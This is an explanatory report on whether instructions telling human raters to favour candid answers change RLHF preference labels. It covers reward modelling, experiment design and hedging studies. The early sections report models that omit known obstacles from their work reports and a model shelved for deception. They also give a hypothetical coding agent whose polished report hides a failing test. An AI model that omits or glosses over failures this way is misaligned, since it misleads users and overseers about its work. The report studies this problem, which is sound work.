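# Do Honesty-First Instructions Change Human Preference Labels?

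## What is an honesty-first instruction, and how would its effect be measured?

AI developers train language models partly on human choices between answers. Raters, whom the developer pays or invites, read two answers to the same prompt and record which is better. Each recorded choice is called a preference label. An honesty-first instruction tells raters to prefer the more truthful and candid answer even when the other is more pleasing. Developers write such instructions hoping to change the labels and, in turn, the models trained on them.

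Suppose a user asks a coding agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step work on a computer) to fix a bug in a billing program and run the tests. The agent fixes the bug, but one of the forty tests still fails. It might write a candid report, meaning one that includes the agent's real uncertainty, limits or failures. This report would say that the bug is gone, 39 tests pass, and the refund test still fails for a reason the agent could not find. Or it might write a glossy report saying that the bug is gone and that the agent ran the full test suite and tidied the surrounding code. Every sentence of the glossy report is true, but it omits the failing test, which the user most needs to know about. Raters left to their own taste often mark an answer down for admitting such problems, and a tired rater might well pick the glossy report.

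Current systems do leave such things out. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models of November 2026 more often failed, in two tests, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the behavior under the heading "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the card's summary that both models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". In September, OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited high levels of deception, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of which covered how it reported the actions it had taken.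 Many parts of training could produce these omissions, so it would be a mistake to blame them on raters. Still, labels on pairs like the billing one push a model toward or away from such omissions, and the developer influences the direction mainly through the guideline.

### From a label to a reward

HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, is a good example of how developers collect labels. Three to five raters independently judged each pair of responses. Each rater picked a point on a scale from −3 ("Response 1 is much better than Response 2") to +3 (the reverse), with no zero, and wrote a justification of one or two sentences. Raters could also mark both responses as invalid. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and the finished dataset has 40,476 pairs.

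A preference label is relative. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, not correct. Developers also tend to reduce fine-grained ratings to a binary label (A won, or B won) before they train a reward model, which learns from these labels to score answers. Those scores then guide the training of the AI system itself.

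The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a rater picks one answer over the other:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the two scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. If A's score is 1 point higher, its chance is about 73%, and if it is 2 points higher, about 88%. These predictions depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change them.

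Training goes label by label. The reward model scores both answers, and the training procedure charges it a penalty of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). The penalty is small if the chosen answer already scored well above the other and large if the model had them the wrong way round, so each label nudges the scores toward the rater's choice, and nudges hardest where the model was most wrong. Now suppose that over many similar pairs raters pick the candid answer with frequency p. At a gap of d in favor of the candid answer, the average penalty is −p log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) log sigmoid(−d). Setting its slope to zero gives sigmoid(d) = p, so the gap that training heads for is

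d = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is the log-odds of the candid answer winning.

All this assumes that labels reach the reward model as raters gave them, and often they don't. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three labels closest to one another. They dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged and rounded them. They also left ties out of reward-model training. In an invented example, the candid report is Response 2, and five raters give +2, +2, −1, −2 and −2. The three closest labels are the negative ones, so the pair enters training as a −2 in favor of the glossy report, and the filter discards the two labels that favored the candid one. If the rater who gave −1 had given +2 instead, the pair would have entered as a +2. The filter is a sensible defense against careless work, but it can turn a small change among raters into a large one in the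 data, or hide the change altogether. Anyone testing an instruction should therefore count the raw labels.

### What guidelines ask of raters

Developers rarely publish the full wording of their instructions. Lambert says the instructions that data buyers and vendors agree on contain "extensive details, corner cases, and priorities", and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Public guidelines differ considerably in how firmly they resolve conflicts between honesty and polish.

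Some of HelpSteer3's instructions to raters are procedural. Wang and colleagues encouraged raters "to use internet search to support their assessment of preferences", such as by checking factual claims, and barred them from using language models to help. Searching makes it easier to catch a false answer, but it will not reveal the failed refund test. The project also explicitly told multilingual raters to "penalize responses that do not respond with the expected language", which makes it clear how to treat an English answer to a Korean question.

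Labeling guidelines seldom include such a clear rule about honesty. Anthropic's early guidelines for its HH-RLHF data listed honesty alongside helpfulness, while OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked truthfulness above helpfulness for most tasks. This difference matters when the two virtues conflict. If a guideline lists "helpful" and "truthful" without ranking them, a rater can pick the glossy report for its helpfulness and believe they have followed the guideline. A priority order rules out that choice, at least in principle.

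Even a priority order can miss the billing case, though. The glossy report contains no false sentence, so a rater who takes "truthful" to mean "free of false statements" will call it a tie on truthfulness and choose the more polished report. To cover this case, an instruction would have to mention omissions. An invented example is "If one answer discloses a failure that the other leaves out, choose the answer that discloses it, even if the other reads better." But a very strict rule, taken literally, would require raters to choose a bare "I don't know" over a long, useful answer with one small error. Guideline writers therefore add exceptions, and every exception leaves some of the decision to the rater's taste.

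### The instruction effect

The instruction effect is the change in the share of raters choosing the candid answer caused by giving the instruction. The demanding word in that definition is "caused". To measure the effect, a researcher would assign raters at random to two groups, give both groups the same pairs and the same base guideline, and add the honesty-first passage for one group only. Chance then spreads taste, care and expertise evenly across the groups, apart from sampling noise, and the estimate is a subtraction:

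instruction effect = candid share in the instructed group − candid share in the control group

The study has to randomize raters rather than pairs, because a rater who has read the honesty-first passage can't forget it before judging the next pair. Ideally, the control group would also read a neutral passage of equal length, because a longer guideline may by itself make people slow down.

Published experiments of this kind on text answers appear to be scarce, and comparing existing datasets instead is risky because their labels can differ for reasons other than the instructions. In HelpSteer3, for example, labels in the general, science and coding portions pile up near −2 and +2, while those in the multilingual portion cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Scale AI, the vendor for the first group, may have trained its raters to give strong verdicts, while another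 vendor, Translated, handled the multilingual tasks. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the answers differed less in quality. The data cannot separate these explanations, even within a single project. Two datasets from different companies, with different guidelines, will usually also differ in raters, prompts and models.

Compliance is separate from the instruction's effect and means choosing as the instruction directs on pairs where it clearly favors one answer. If 90% of instructed raters pick the candid answer on some set of pairs, but 88% of the control group does the same, compliance is high and the effect is only two percentage points. Agreement among raters can't replace either measure. The HelpSteer3 labels reach a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 after filtering (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give), but raters who all picked the glossy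 report would agree perfectly.

Here is a worked example with invented numbers. In the control group, 42% of labels go to the candid answer. In the instructed group, 55% do. The instruction effect is 13 percentage points, and the Bradley-Terry conversion gives

- control group: ln(0.42 / 0.58) = −0.32
- instructed group: ln(0.55 / 0.45) = +0.20

The reward model would therefore learn to score the candid answer higher than the glossy one, reversing the sign of the reward gap. Under the old labels, a developer who generates several answers and keeps the top scorer would keep the glossy report every time, although 42% of raters had objected to it.

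Other training methods respond more smoothly, but they can still magnify the shift. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. It scores an answer as β log(π / π_ref), where π is the probability that the trained model writes the answer, π_ref is the probability under the original model, and β is a constant that controls how far the trained model can move from the original. Suppose β is 0.1 and the original model is equally likely to write either report. In theory, the trained model would write the candid report about 4% of the time if 42% of labels favored it, and about 88% of the time if 55% did. Real training stops short of this solution, and a model learns from thousands of different pairs, so these figures show the direction of the effect more than its size.

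The same change in percentage points can correspond to very different changes in the reward gap. A rise from 42% to 55% moves the gap by 0.52, while a rise from 85% to 98%, also 13 points, moves it by 2.16 without changing which answer wins. The starting share is therefore worth reporting along with the effect.

### Warranted and unwarranted hedges

Even if the experiment finds the 13-point effect, honesty may not explain it. The instruction may have taught raters that the developer wants answers that express doubt. To test this, the researcher needs pairs in which the answer that expresses doubt is the wrong choice.

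A warranted hedge is an expression of doubt that matches how likely the answer is to be wrong. Researchers can test for this by asking a model each of a set of questions with known answers many times. "I'm about 60% sure" is warranted if the model gets that question right six times in ten, but not if it gets it right 99 times in a hundred. In the billing example, the hedge would be unwarranted if all forty tests passed and the agent wrote that some might still be failing. That report is hedged but not candid, because the doubt is not real, and an honesty-first instruction directs raters to choose the plain report instead.

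The table gives two invented outcomes of such a test, starting from the same control group.

| Share choosing the hedged answer | No instruction | Instructed, raters like all hedges | Instructed, raters tell hedges apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge is warranted | 42% | 55% | 55% |
| Hedge is unwarranted | 42% | 55% | 35% |

The two outcomes are identical on warranted pairs. If the share rises by 13 points in both rows, raters have learned to prefer hedging rather than honesty, and a reward model trained on their labels would favor hedges by 0.20 whether or not doubt is justified. In the last column, the gap is +0.20 where doubt is justified and −0.62 where it isn't. The number to report is the change on warranted pairs minus the change on unwarranted pairs, which is zero points in the first case and 20 in the second.

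Research on language models has run into the same problem. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can ignore misleading hints attached to a question. They wrote each of 1,000 questions in four versions that differed only in the added context: none, misleading, correct, or irrelevant. Training one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with DPO on the misleading cases alone made it slightly better at resisting bad hints, but its accuracy fell sharply when the hint was right, because it had learned to distrust hints in general. Training on a balance of all four versions avoided this. For another small model, Qwen3-4B, balanced training cut the rate at which a misleading hint turned a correct answer wrong from 35.0% to 16.3%, with no loss on the other three versions. Human raters may not overgeneralize in the same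 way, but a test of them should also include cases where suspicion is a mistake, because without those cases we couldn't distinguish good judgment from blanket suspicion.

Human raters who cannot see the test log cannot tell whether the hedge in a report is warranted, and may sensibly follow a rule of thumb such as "prefer the careful one". Equal rises in both rows could then result from missing information as much as from a misread guideline. The researcher can check by showing the log to a random half of the raters in each group. If the rises differ between rows only for raters who saw the log, the instruction was fine and the raters needed better evidence.

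### How many labels a test needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect that is really there. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups with true shares p₀ and p₁, the number of labels needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where 7.85 comes from those two targets. To detect a move from 50% to 55%, this gives about 1,560 labels per group. The 13-point effect in the worked example would need only about 230. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the bill, so a small study that finds nothing may say very little about modest effects.

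The formula also assumes that every label is independent, as if each came from a different person. In practice one rater gives dozens, and those labels can share a personal taste, such as a liking for confident prose. The intra-rater correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike one person's labels are than labels from different people. With m labels per rater, the required number of labels grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If each rater gives 50 labels and ρ is only 0.05, the factor is 3.45, which raises the requirement from 1,560 to about 5,400 labels per group, from 108 raters.

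Each additional label from the same rater adds less information. At that correlation, 50 labels from one rater carry as much information as 14 or 15 independent labels, and no number of labels from that rater could carry more than 20 would, so it is better to hire more raters. The choice of pairs raises a similar problem. If everyone judges the same twenty pairs, the result may be precise for those pairs but tell us little about the next batch.

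These tests are inexpensive by industry standards. Two groups of 108 raters would produce 10,800 labels, less than a tenth of the at least 121,000 that went into HelpSteer3. The test with warranted and unwarranted hedges needs more labels because it compares two changes, each with its own noise. Detecting a five-point difference between them takes about 3,100 independent labels in each of four cells, or about 12,500 in all. If every rater judges both kinds of pair, any general preference a rater has for hedged or confident answers cancels out within that rater's labels, and much of the penalty for collecting repeated labels from the same person goes away.

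## What do raters choose when nobody asks them to favor candor?

To judge an honesty-first instruction, a developer needs to know what people would have chosen without it. Public voting sites offer one such baseline. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of them, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer, without any guidelines. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar site run by the French government had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, all from unpaid visitors. Some people train models on these votes, so visitors' unguided preferences can end up in AI systems.

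### What arena voters reward

In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analyzed which features seem to drive Chatbot Arena votes. They took 5,240 single-turn pairs in which the user had picked a winner, covering ten kinds of task, such as code, advice and creative writing, plus a group of unsafe requests. They mostly used GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to describe the answers on 29 properties. The model rated most properties from 0 to 3, including how friendly the answer was, how clear it was, and how far it "admits limits". It also listed each answer's errors and classified them as minor, moderate or severe.

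Each pair then became a row of 29 numbers. A property scores +1 if answer A does better on it, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are level. For errors, fewer is better. Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to these rows, separately for each group of prompts:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

Here φ is a property's score on the pair and α is the weight that voters seem to give it. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the gap between the two answers calculated from their properties. The regression is Bayesian. Its prior treats each weight as probably near zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, and the estimate moves away from zero only as far as the votes support. If A beats B on one property and they are level on the rest, A's chance of winning is sigmoid(α), so 50% means that voters are indifferent to that property. The difference from 50%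 is the win-rate change, which is how much more or less often people choose an answer with the property when the other measured properties are equal. The fitted models predicted about 78% of the human votes correctly.

Voters were lenient about errors. The table gives the chance that an answer with fewer errors than its rival wins, averaged over the groups.

| The answer has fewer | Arena voters | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
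|---|---|---|
| minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |

Some voters may have noticed an error and forgiven it, while others never noticed it, and the figures do not distinguish between the two. The contrast with GPT-4-Turbo also deserves less weight because the same model drew up the list of errors, so its results partly reflect consistency with its own earlier judgments. Li and colleagues checked a sample by hand and accepted 160 of the 188 errors on the list. False entries tend to pull the human figures toward 50%, so voters may be slightly less lenient than they appear.

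Admitting limits fared worse, ranking among the three properties voters liked least in nine of the eleven groups. The exceptions were exam questions and functional writing, such as emails. When GPT-4-Turbo chose, the property ranked in the bottom three in only two groups. A low rank doesn't show how large the penalty is, but even a moderate one would matter. If, for illustration, an answer that admits a limit had a 40% chance of beating an otherwise equal rival, the admission would have a weight of −0.41. Having fewer severe errors has a weight of +0.53. An answer that does both would total +0.12 and win about 53% of the time, so the admission would cancel most of the benefit of having fewer severe errors.

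"Admit limits" covers several different things, so this result doesn't establish a dislike of candor. GPT-4-Turbo's instructions for the property mention missing capabilities (such as no internet access), replies of the "I cannot do something" kind, and admissions of mistakes. Li and colleagues found the dislike especially clear for unsafe requests and casual conversation. On an unsafe request, "I cannot" is a refusal, and a user who wanted the forbidden content will naturally vote for the model that supplied it. Even on a harmless request, a reply that the model can't browse the web often leaves the question unanswered. The regression gives an admission the same weight whether it accompanies a useful answer or replaces one. A hedge such as "I'm about 60% sure" may not count as an admission.

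The weights are also correlations, drawn from users who received no honesty instruction and chose between answers that differed in unmeasured ways. Li and colleagues went further by giving four models standing instructions to display either the three properties a judge liked most or the three it liked least. Two of the researchers then served as human judges, comparing the models' answers to 80 prompts with reference answers from GPT-4-Turbo. Adding the least-liked properties cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's win rate from 23.75% to 3.75%, and GPT-4-Turbo's from 50% to 35%. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat lost only 2.5 points, or two prompts out of 80. So disliked properties can make an answer lose votes, but each instruction combined three properties, and we can't tell how much of the loss came from admissions.

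### When only one feature changes

A better way to find out what people think of a feature is to change only that feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Both answers in a pair had therefore been rewritten, so any traces of rewriting should appear in both. For each feature except vagueness, paid raters recruited online judged 100 pairs, with three votes per pair. Unlike arena voters, these raters had to justify their choices in writing.

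These raters chose the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs, compared with 60.1% for reward models, and the answer with more jargon in 20.9%, compared with 47.5%. They split about evenly on flattery, whereas language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs. Lists were the only stylistic feature that raters favored about as often as reward models did.

The result for flattery can be reconciled with Li and colleagues' finding that "support stances" was the property voters liked most when their question revealed an opinion. An answer can support someone's view in substance without telling them how insightful they are. Bharadwaj and colleagues mostly added that kind of praise without changing the answer's substance.

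The results for jargon suggest that a feature's correlation with votes may not show what people think of the feature itself. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer had any, but in the rewritten pairs, most people rejected it. The two sets differ in raters and prompts, so the comparison isn't clean, but a plausible explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers tends to accompany expertise or detail, and people were voting for those. Admissions in arena answers tend to accompany a failure to answer the question, so people's attitude to the admission alone could be quite different from what the arena weights suggest, and might even have the opposite sign.

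Vagueness is the feature most relevant to the billing example. The questions here were about language processing research, so three of the authors judged the pairs themselves. Reward models picked the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, much more often than the humans did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Experts studying vagueness are probably better at spotting it than the average rater, so this is likely a favorable case for human judgment.

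"Vague" here means unspecific, which is different from hedged. "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" is vague but highly assertive, meaning that it is worded confidently, whether or not it is correct. The glossy billing report is somewhat similar because it mentions the test suite but omits the results, which the candid report includes. A rater who values specifics has a reason to prefer the candid report even without instructions about honesty.

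### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Psychologists have studied doubt more directly, mostly with people predicting sports results. In Gaertig and Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), 4,806 participants across 11 studies received advice on an uncertain event and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. The researchers varied the adviser's confidence separately from the certainty of the advice. In the examples in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), an unconfident adviser would begin with "I am not sure, but I think". A confident adviser could still give uncertain advice, such as a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs would win, or a range for the total number of points.

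Participants marked down advisers who said they were not sure, but not advice that contained probabilities or ranges. When they had to choose between two advisers, most leaned toward the one who gave uncertain advice. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth Review, was that people disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably".

Expressing uncertainty about the world ("there is a 57 percent chance"), rather than about oneself ("I'm not sure"), can make people more likely to follow advice. In Gaertig and Simmons (2023), *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, 17,615 participants made a forecast, saw a best guess from an adviser or a statistical model, and decided how far to follow it, with bonuses for accuracy. Some also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. Those participants followed the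 advice more in 11 of the 12 studies, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The pattern held whether the advice was good or bad.

This may not apply directly to preference labels. An adviser who claims to know tomorrow's score looks foolish because nobody knows it. But somebody could usually look up the answer to a factual question, so hedging may suggest that the speaker hasn't checked. The forecasters in the 2023 studies also stood to earn money from good advice, whereas a rater typically gains nothing if the chosen answer turns out to be true.

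*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of hedge on factual questions. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. In one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half opened with "It's not clear, but it seems". A control group saw no hedges. The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so both right and wrong answers were hedged.

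| | No hedges | Hedges about the speaker | Hedges about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Willing to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

Every difference between the first two columns is statistically significant, and none between the first and third is. This fits the sports studies, where only the hedge about the speaker made people less willing to use the system. The pattern is less clear for single answers. In the group that saw hedges about the world, people agreed with 84.7% of the plain answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones. The drop for hedges about the speaker was smaller, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and could have been chance. So a hedge about the world, such as "It's not clear", made people doubt the answer but not less willing to use the system. Because raters label answers rather than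 systems, such a hedge may make an answer less likely to be preferred even if it protects the system's reputation.

How strongly an answer commits to a claim may matter as much as whether the doubt is about the speaker's knowledge or about the world. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer after various opening phrases. They did so 96% of the time after "I am certain it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", and 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The rate was also 4% after "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's", which expresses doubt about the world. The percentages move in steps of four points, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, but noise is unlikely to explain the 48-point gap between "pretty sure" and the two "maybe" phrases. A listener can use "a 57 percent chance" to decide how much to rely on an answer, but learns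 little from "maybe". An instruction that rewards doubt of any kind would credit both.

### When it makes sense to mark down a hedge

Agreement and reliance differ from preference. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges relied less on the AI and got more questions right. A rater might appreciate such a hedge, or might take it as a sign that the answer is wrong and choose the other one.

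Raters can often reasonably treat a hedge as a sign of error. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that when language models hedged without being told to, their answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without a hedge. If a hedged and an unhedged answer were paired, and their errors were independent and occurred at those rates, the unhedged answer would be the right one in about 73% of pairs where exactly one was right. The real figure is probably lower, because models may hedge more on hard questions, where the unhedged answer is also more likely to be wrong. Still, a rater who cares only about correctness and can't check the facts could reject most hedged answers without disliking hedges.

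The rule has limits even for this rater. In the same study, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a confident tone is poor evidence that an answer is right. Answers that say "I'm not sure" and are wrong 64% of the time may well be candid, but they are not very good answers. A baseline that groups all hedged answers together mixes a penalty for doubt with a penalty for error, and an honesty-first instruction is meant to remove only the first. To separate the two penalties, a researcher could pair two answers that make the same claim, one with a warranted hedge and one without.

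People can use hedges well when the hedges mark the AI's errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the experimenters added hedges only to the turns where the AI was wrong. Acceptance of wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed (79% and 74%). When the hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of 42 landed on correct turns, and the benefit was no longer clear. Acceptance of the hedged wrong turns fell by 15.8 points and acceptance of correct turns by 18.4, but neither change was statistically significant. A rater who has learned from everyday use that hedges are this unreliable has little reason to reward them.

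### Admitted failure

The candid billing report openly discloses that part of the work failed, which goes further than a hedge. An AI can admit failure more simply by saying it can't answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people each read 18 answers and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Some answers were correct and some were false. Four of the five groups also saw a few refusals. In two of those four groups, the refusals were only a sentence like "I'm unable to answer that question."

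Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals. In the group that saw no refusals, average satisfaction was roughly 3.8 for correct answers and 3.0 for false ones. Refusals without an explanation scored about 1.2, close to the bottom of the scale. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so not everyone believed them.

The refusal's low score doesn't show that people prefer an answer they know to be false. Nobody told the participants which answers were false, and their accuracy ratings for false answers averaged around the middle of the scale. Someone who thinks an answer has a fair chance of being right can sensibly prefer it to no answer. The AI that refused also both failed to answer and said so, and participants could have marked it down entirely for failing to answer, not for its candor.

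The experiment also compared refusals with and without a reason, such as the AI having found conflicting information. When only two of the 18 answers were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. Being more forthcoming about a failure can therefore raise satisfaction, at least when failures are rare, but it stays far below satisfaction with a false answer. Refusals had no detectable effect on how people rated the system as a whole. However, preference labels come from comparing pairs of answers, and the penalty for refusing appeared in ratings of individual answers.

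None of these experiments separates the effect of admitting a failure from the effect of the failure, and in none of them did people rate an agent's report on unfinished work. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need two reports on the same job, like the candid and glossy reports on the billing bug, where the refund test fails either way. Raters who see the test log know that the work is equally good, so any who choose the glossy report do so despite the omission. Raters who see only the reports may reasonably conclude that the agent with the glossy report did better work, and they would then penalize the candid agent in their labels for a failure that both agents share.

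## What happened in datasets whose raters were asked to value honesty?

Anthropic and OpenAI both told raters to value honesty when they collected preference labels for their early assistants. Neither company reports having a comparison group that didn't get this instruction, so there is no baseline for measuring its effect. Anthropic's published labels show how uncertain answers fared among raters who had the instruction. Researchers can also compare these labels with ones that other projects collected under different guidelines, as a natural experiment in which nobody assigned people to groups.

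### What Anthropic told its raters

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and picked one to continue with. In the helpfulness part of the project, Anthropic asked them to pick the "more helpful and honest" reply and told them that "lying isn't helpful". Otherwise, it mostly let them use their own intuitions.

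Anthropic was firmer on a separate page of expanded instructions, where it asked raters to fact-check specific claims and be very careful not to reward false ones. In one worked example, a user asked the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, which the model could not know without internet access. Anthropic called a reply that quoted $317 "a terrible response" and told raters never to reward such behavior. It praised a reply that admitted the problem, recommended a search engine and then guessed a few hundred dollars. It also considered "I can't do internet searches, so I can't help" a good response, though less helpful than the one with the rough guess.

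These examples rank a plain admission of ignorance above a confidently invented answer, as an honesty-first instruction should. They don't cover the harder choice between such an admission and a useful answer with a small error. Bai and colleagues also don't report how many raters opened the page.

Anthropic did not expect raters to check many facts, and apparently the raters didn't. They often preferred replies with links that led nowhere, although a link can be tested with one click and the expanded instructions warned that the model frequently made up websites. This is the closest the paper comes to measuring compliance, because the instructions clearly counted made-up links against a reply. However, the paper reports only that this happened "often", without giving a rate, and a reply with a dead link can still be the better of two bad replies.

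Anthropic vetted raters mainly on how well they wrote, not on how they judged. Its researchers labeled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues suspect that this sample was unrepresentative, and the figure covers disagreements of every kind, so it is weak evidence about honesty in particular. At one point roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data, so the labels reflect the habits of a few individuals far more than the size of the dataset suggests.

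### How answers that expressed doubt fared

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict people's choices in HH-RLHF and six other datasets. They derived a separate list of features from each dataset in three steps, whereas Li and colleagues had started from a fixed list of 29 properties.

The first step turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then compresses the difference into 32 numbers and reconstructs it from them. On average, only four of the 32 are nonzero for a given pair. With so few, the reconstruction works best if each number represents a contrast that recurs across many pairs, such as one answer using lists while the other doesn't. The number's sign shows which answer has the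 feature. The network gets no information about which answer people chose.

The features come without names, so the second step is to describe them. GPT-5 read five pairs in which a feature was strong and wrote a short description of how the two answers differed. It did this five times per feature, with different pairs. For each description, a smaller model read 300 other pairs and marked which answer in each pair fit the description better. Movva and colleagues kept the description that best matched the feature's values, and dropped the feature if that match was not statistically significant. For HH-RLHF, 24 of the 32 features survived.

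The third step brings in the preference labels, with a separate regression for each feature:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and the regression estimates α, β and γ from the labels. Without ℓ, a short "I don't know" might appear to lose because it expressed doubt when it lost because it was short. Movva and colleagues calculated the win-rate change as the predicted chance that A wins when A has the feature minus the predicted chance that A wins when B has it, with length held constant.

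In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly had a win-rate change of −14 points. Only one other feature, going along with violent or illegal requests, did as badly. The measure compares an answer's win rate when it has the feature with its win rate when its rival has it, so −14 means that the uncertain answer wins about 43% of the time and its rival 57%. On Li and colleagues' scale, which starts from an even 50%, the penalty would be 7 points. In Bradley-Terry terms, the uncertain answer has a reward gap of ln(0.43 / 0.57) = −0.28.

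### Doubt or evasion?

"Expresses uncertainty/deflects" covers both an honest "I'm not sure" and a dodge, and dodges may make up much of it. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, one of the features they found was deflecting "by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge instead of providing a substantive answer". Such an answer doesn't give users what they need, even if it is sincere. Anthropic's instructions told raters to rank the bare "I can't help" below the reply with a rough guess, so some of the 14-point penalty may come from raters following those instructions.

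The red-team labels probably make the average penalty for uncertain or evasive answers look milder than it was among raters who were choosing the helpful and honest reply. About 44,000 of the 162,000 comparisons came from a task in which raters tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* reply, and the published dataset counts the other reply as the winner. Honesty played no part in that choice, and an evasive reply to a harmful request is fairly safe. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), confirms that crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to such requests. If uncertain or evasive answers were equally common in both parts of the dataset and won 55% of the red-team pairs, for example, they would have won only about 39% of the helpfulness pairs to reach 43% overall.

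Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. This excluded many of the questions on which a researcher could check whether a hedge was warranted. The features also explain HH-RLHF less well than the other datasets, achieving only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 93% for Chatbot Arena. They therefore miss most of what drove the HH-RLHF raters' choices.

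### The same question in other datasets

The table shows the most closely related features that Movva and colleagues found elsewhere. The last column converts each win-rate change into the chance that an answer with the feature beats one without it.

| Dataset | Whose choices | The answer… | Win-rate change | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors with no guideline | is cautious and noncommittal | −21 | about 40% |
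| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers told to value honesty | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM | People discussing values with models | expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 45% |
| PRISM | As above | asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 46% |
| Community Alignment | People discussing values with a model | depends on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 | about 50% |
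| Reddit | Forum users voting on comments | is definitive | +8 | 54% |

Comparing HH-RLHF with the other datasets doesn't isolate the effect of Anthropic's instruction, because the datasets differ in almost everything else. For example, the Reddit "answers" are comments written by people, and Arena's cautious answers were judged by users who, as Li and colleagues found, already disliked admitted limits. The instruction would seem to have helped uncertain answers by 3 or 4 points if Arena is the baseline, but to have hurt them by 2 if PRISM is.

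PRISM and Community Alignment show how much these other differences can matter. Both asked people to start "values-guided" conversations, but the resulting features have little in common. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and they differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers with "diverse values", and those differed mainly in content. If the same instruction can produce such different data, we can learn very little about the effect of instructions by comparing two datasets that used different ones.

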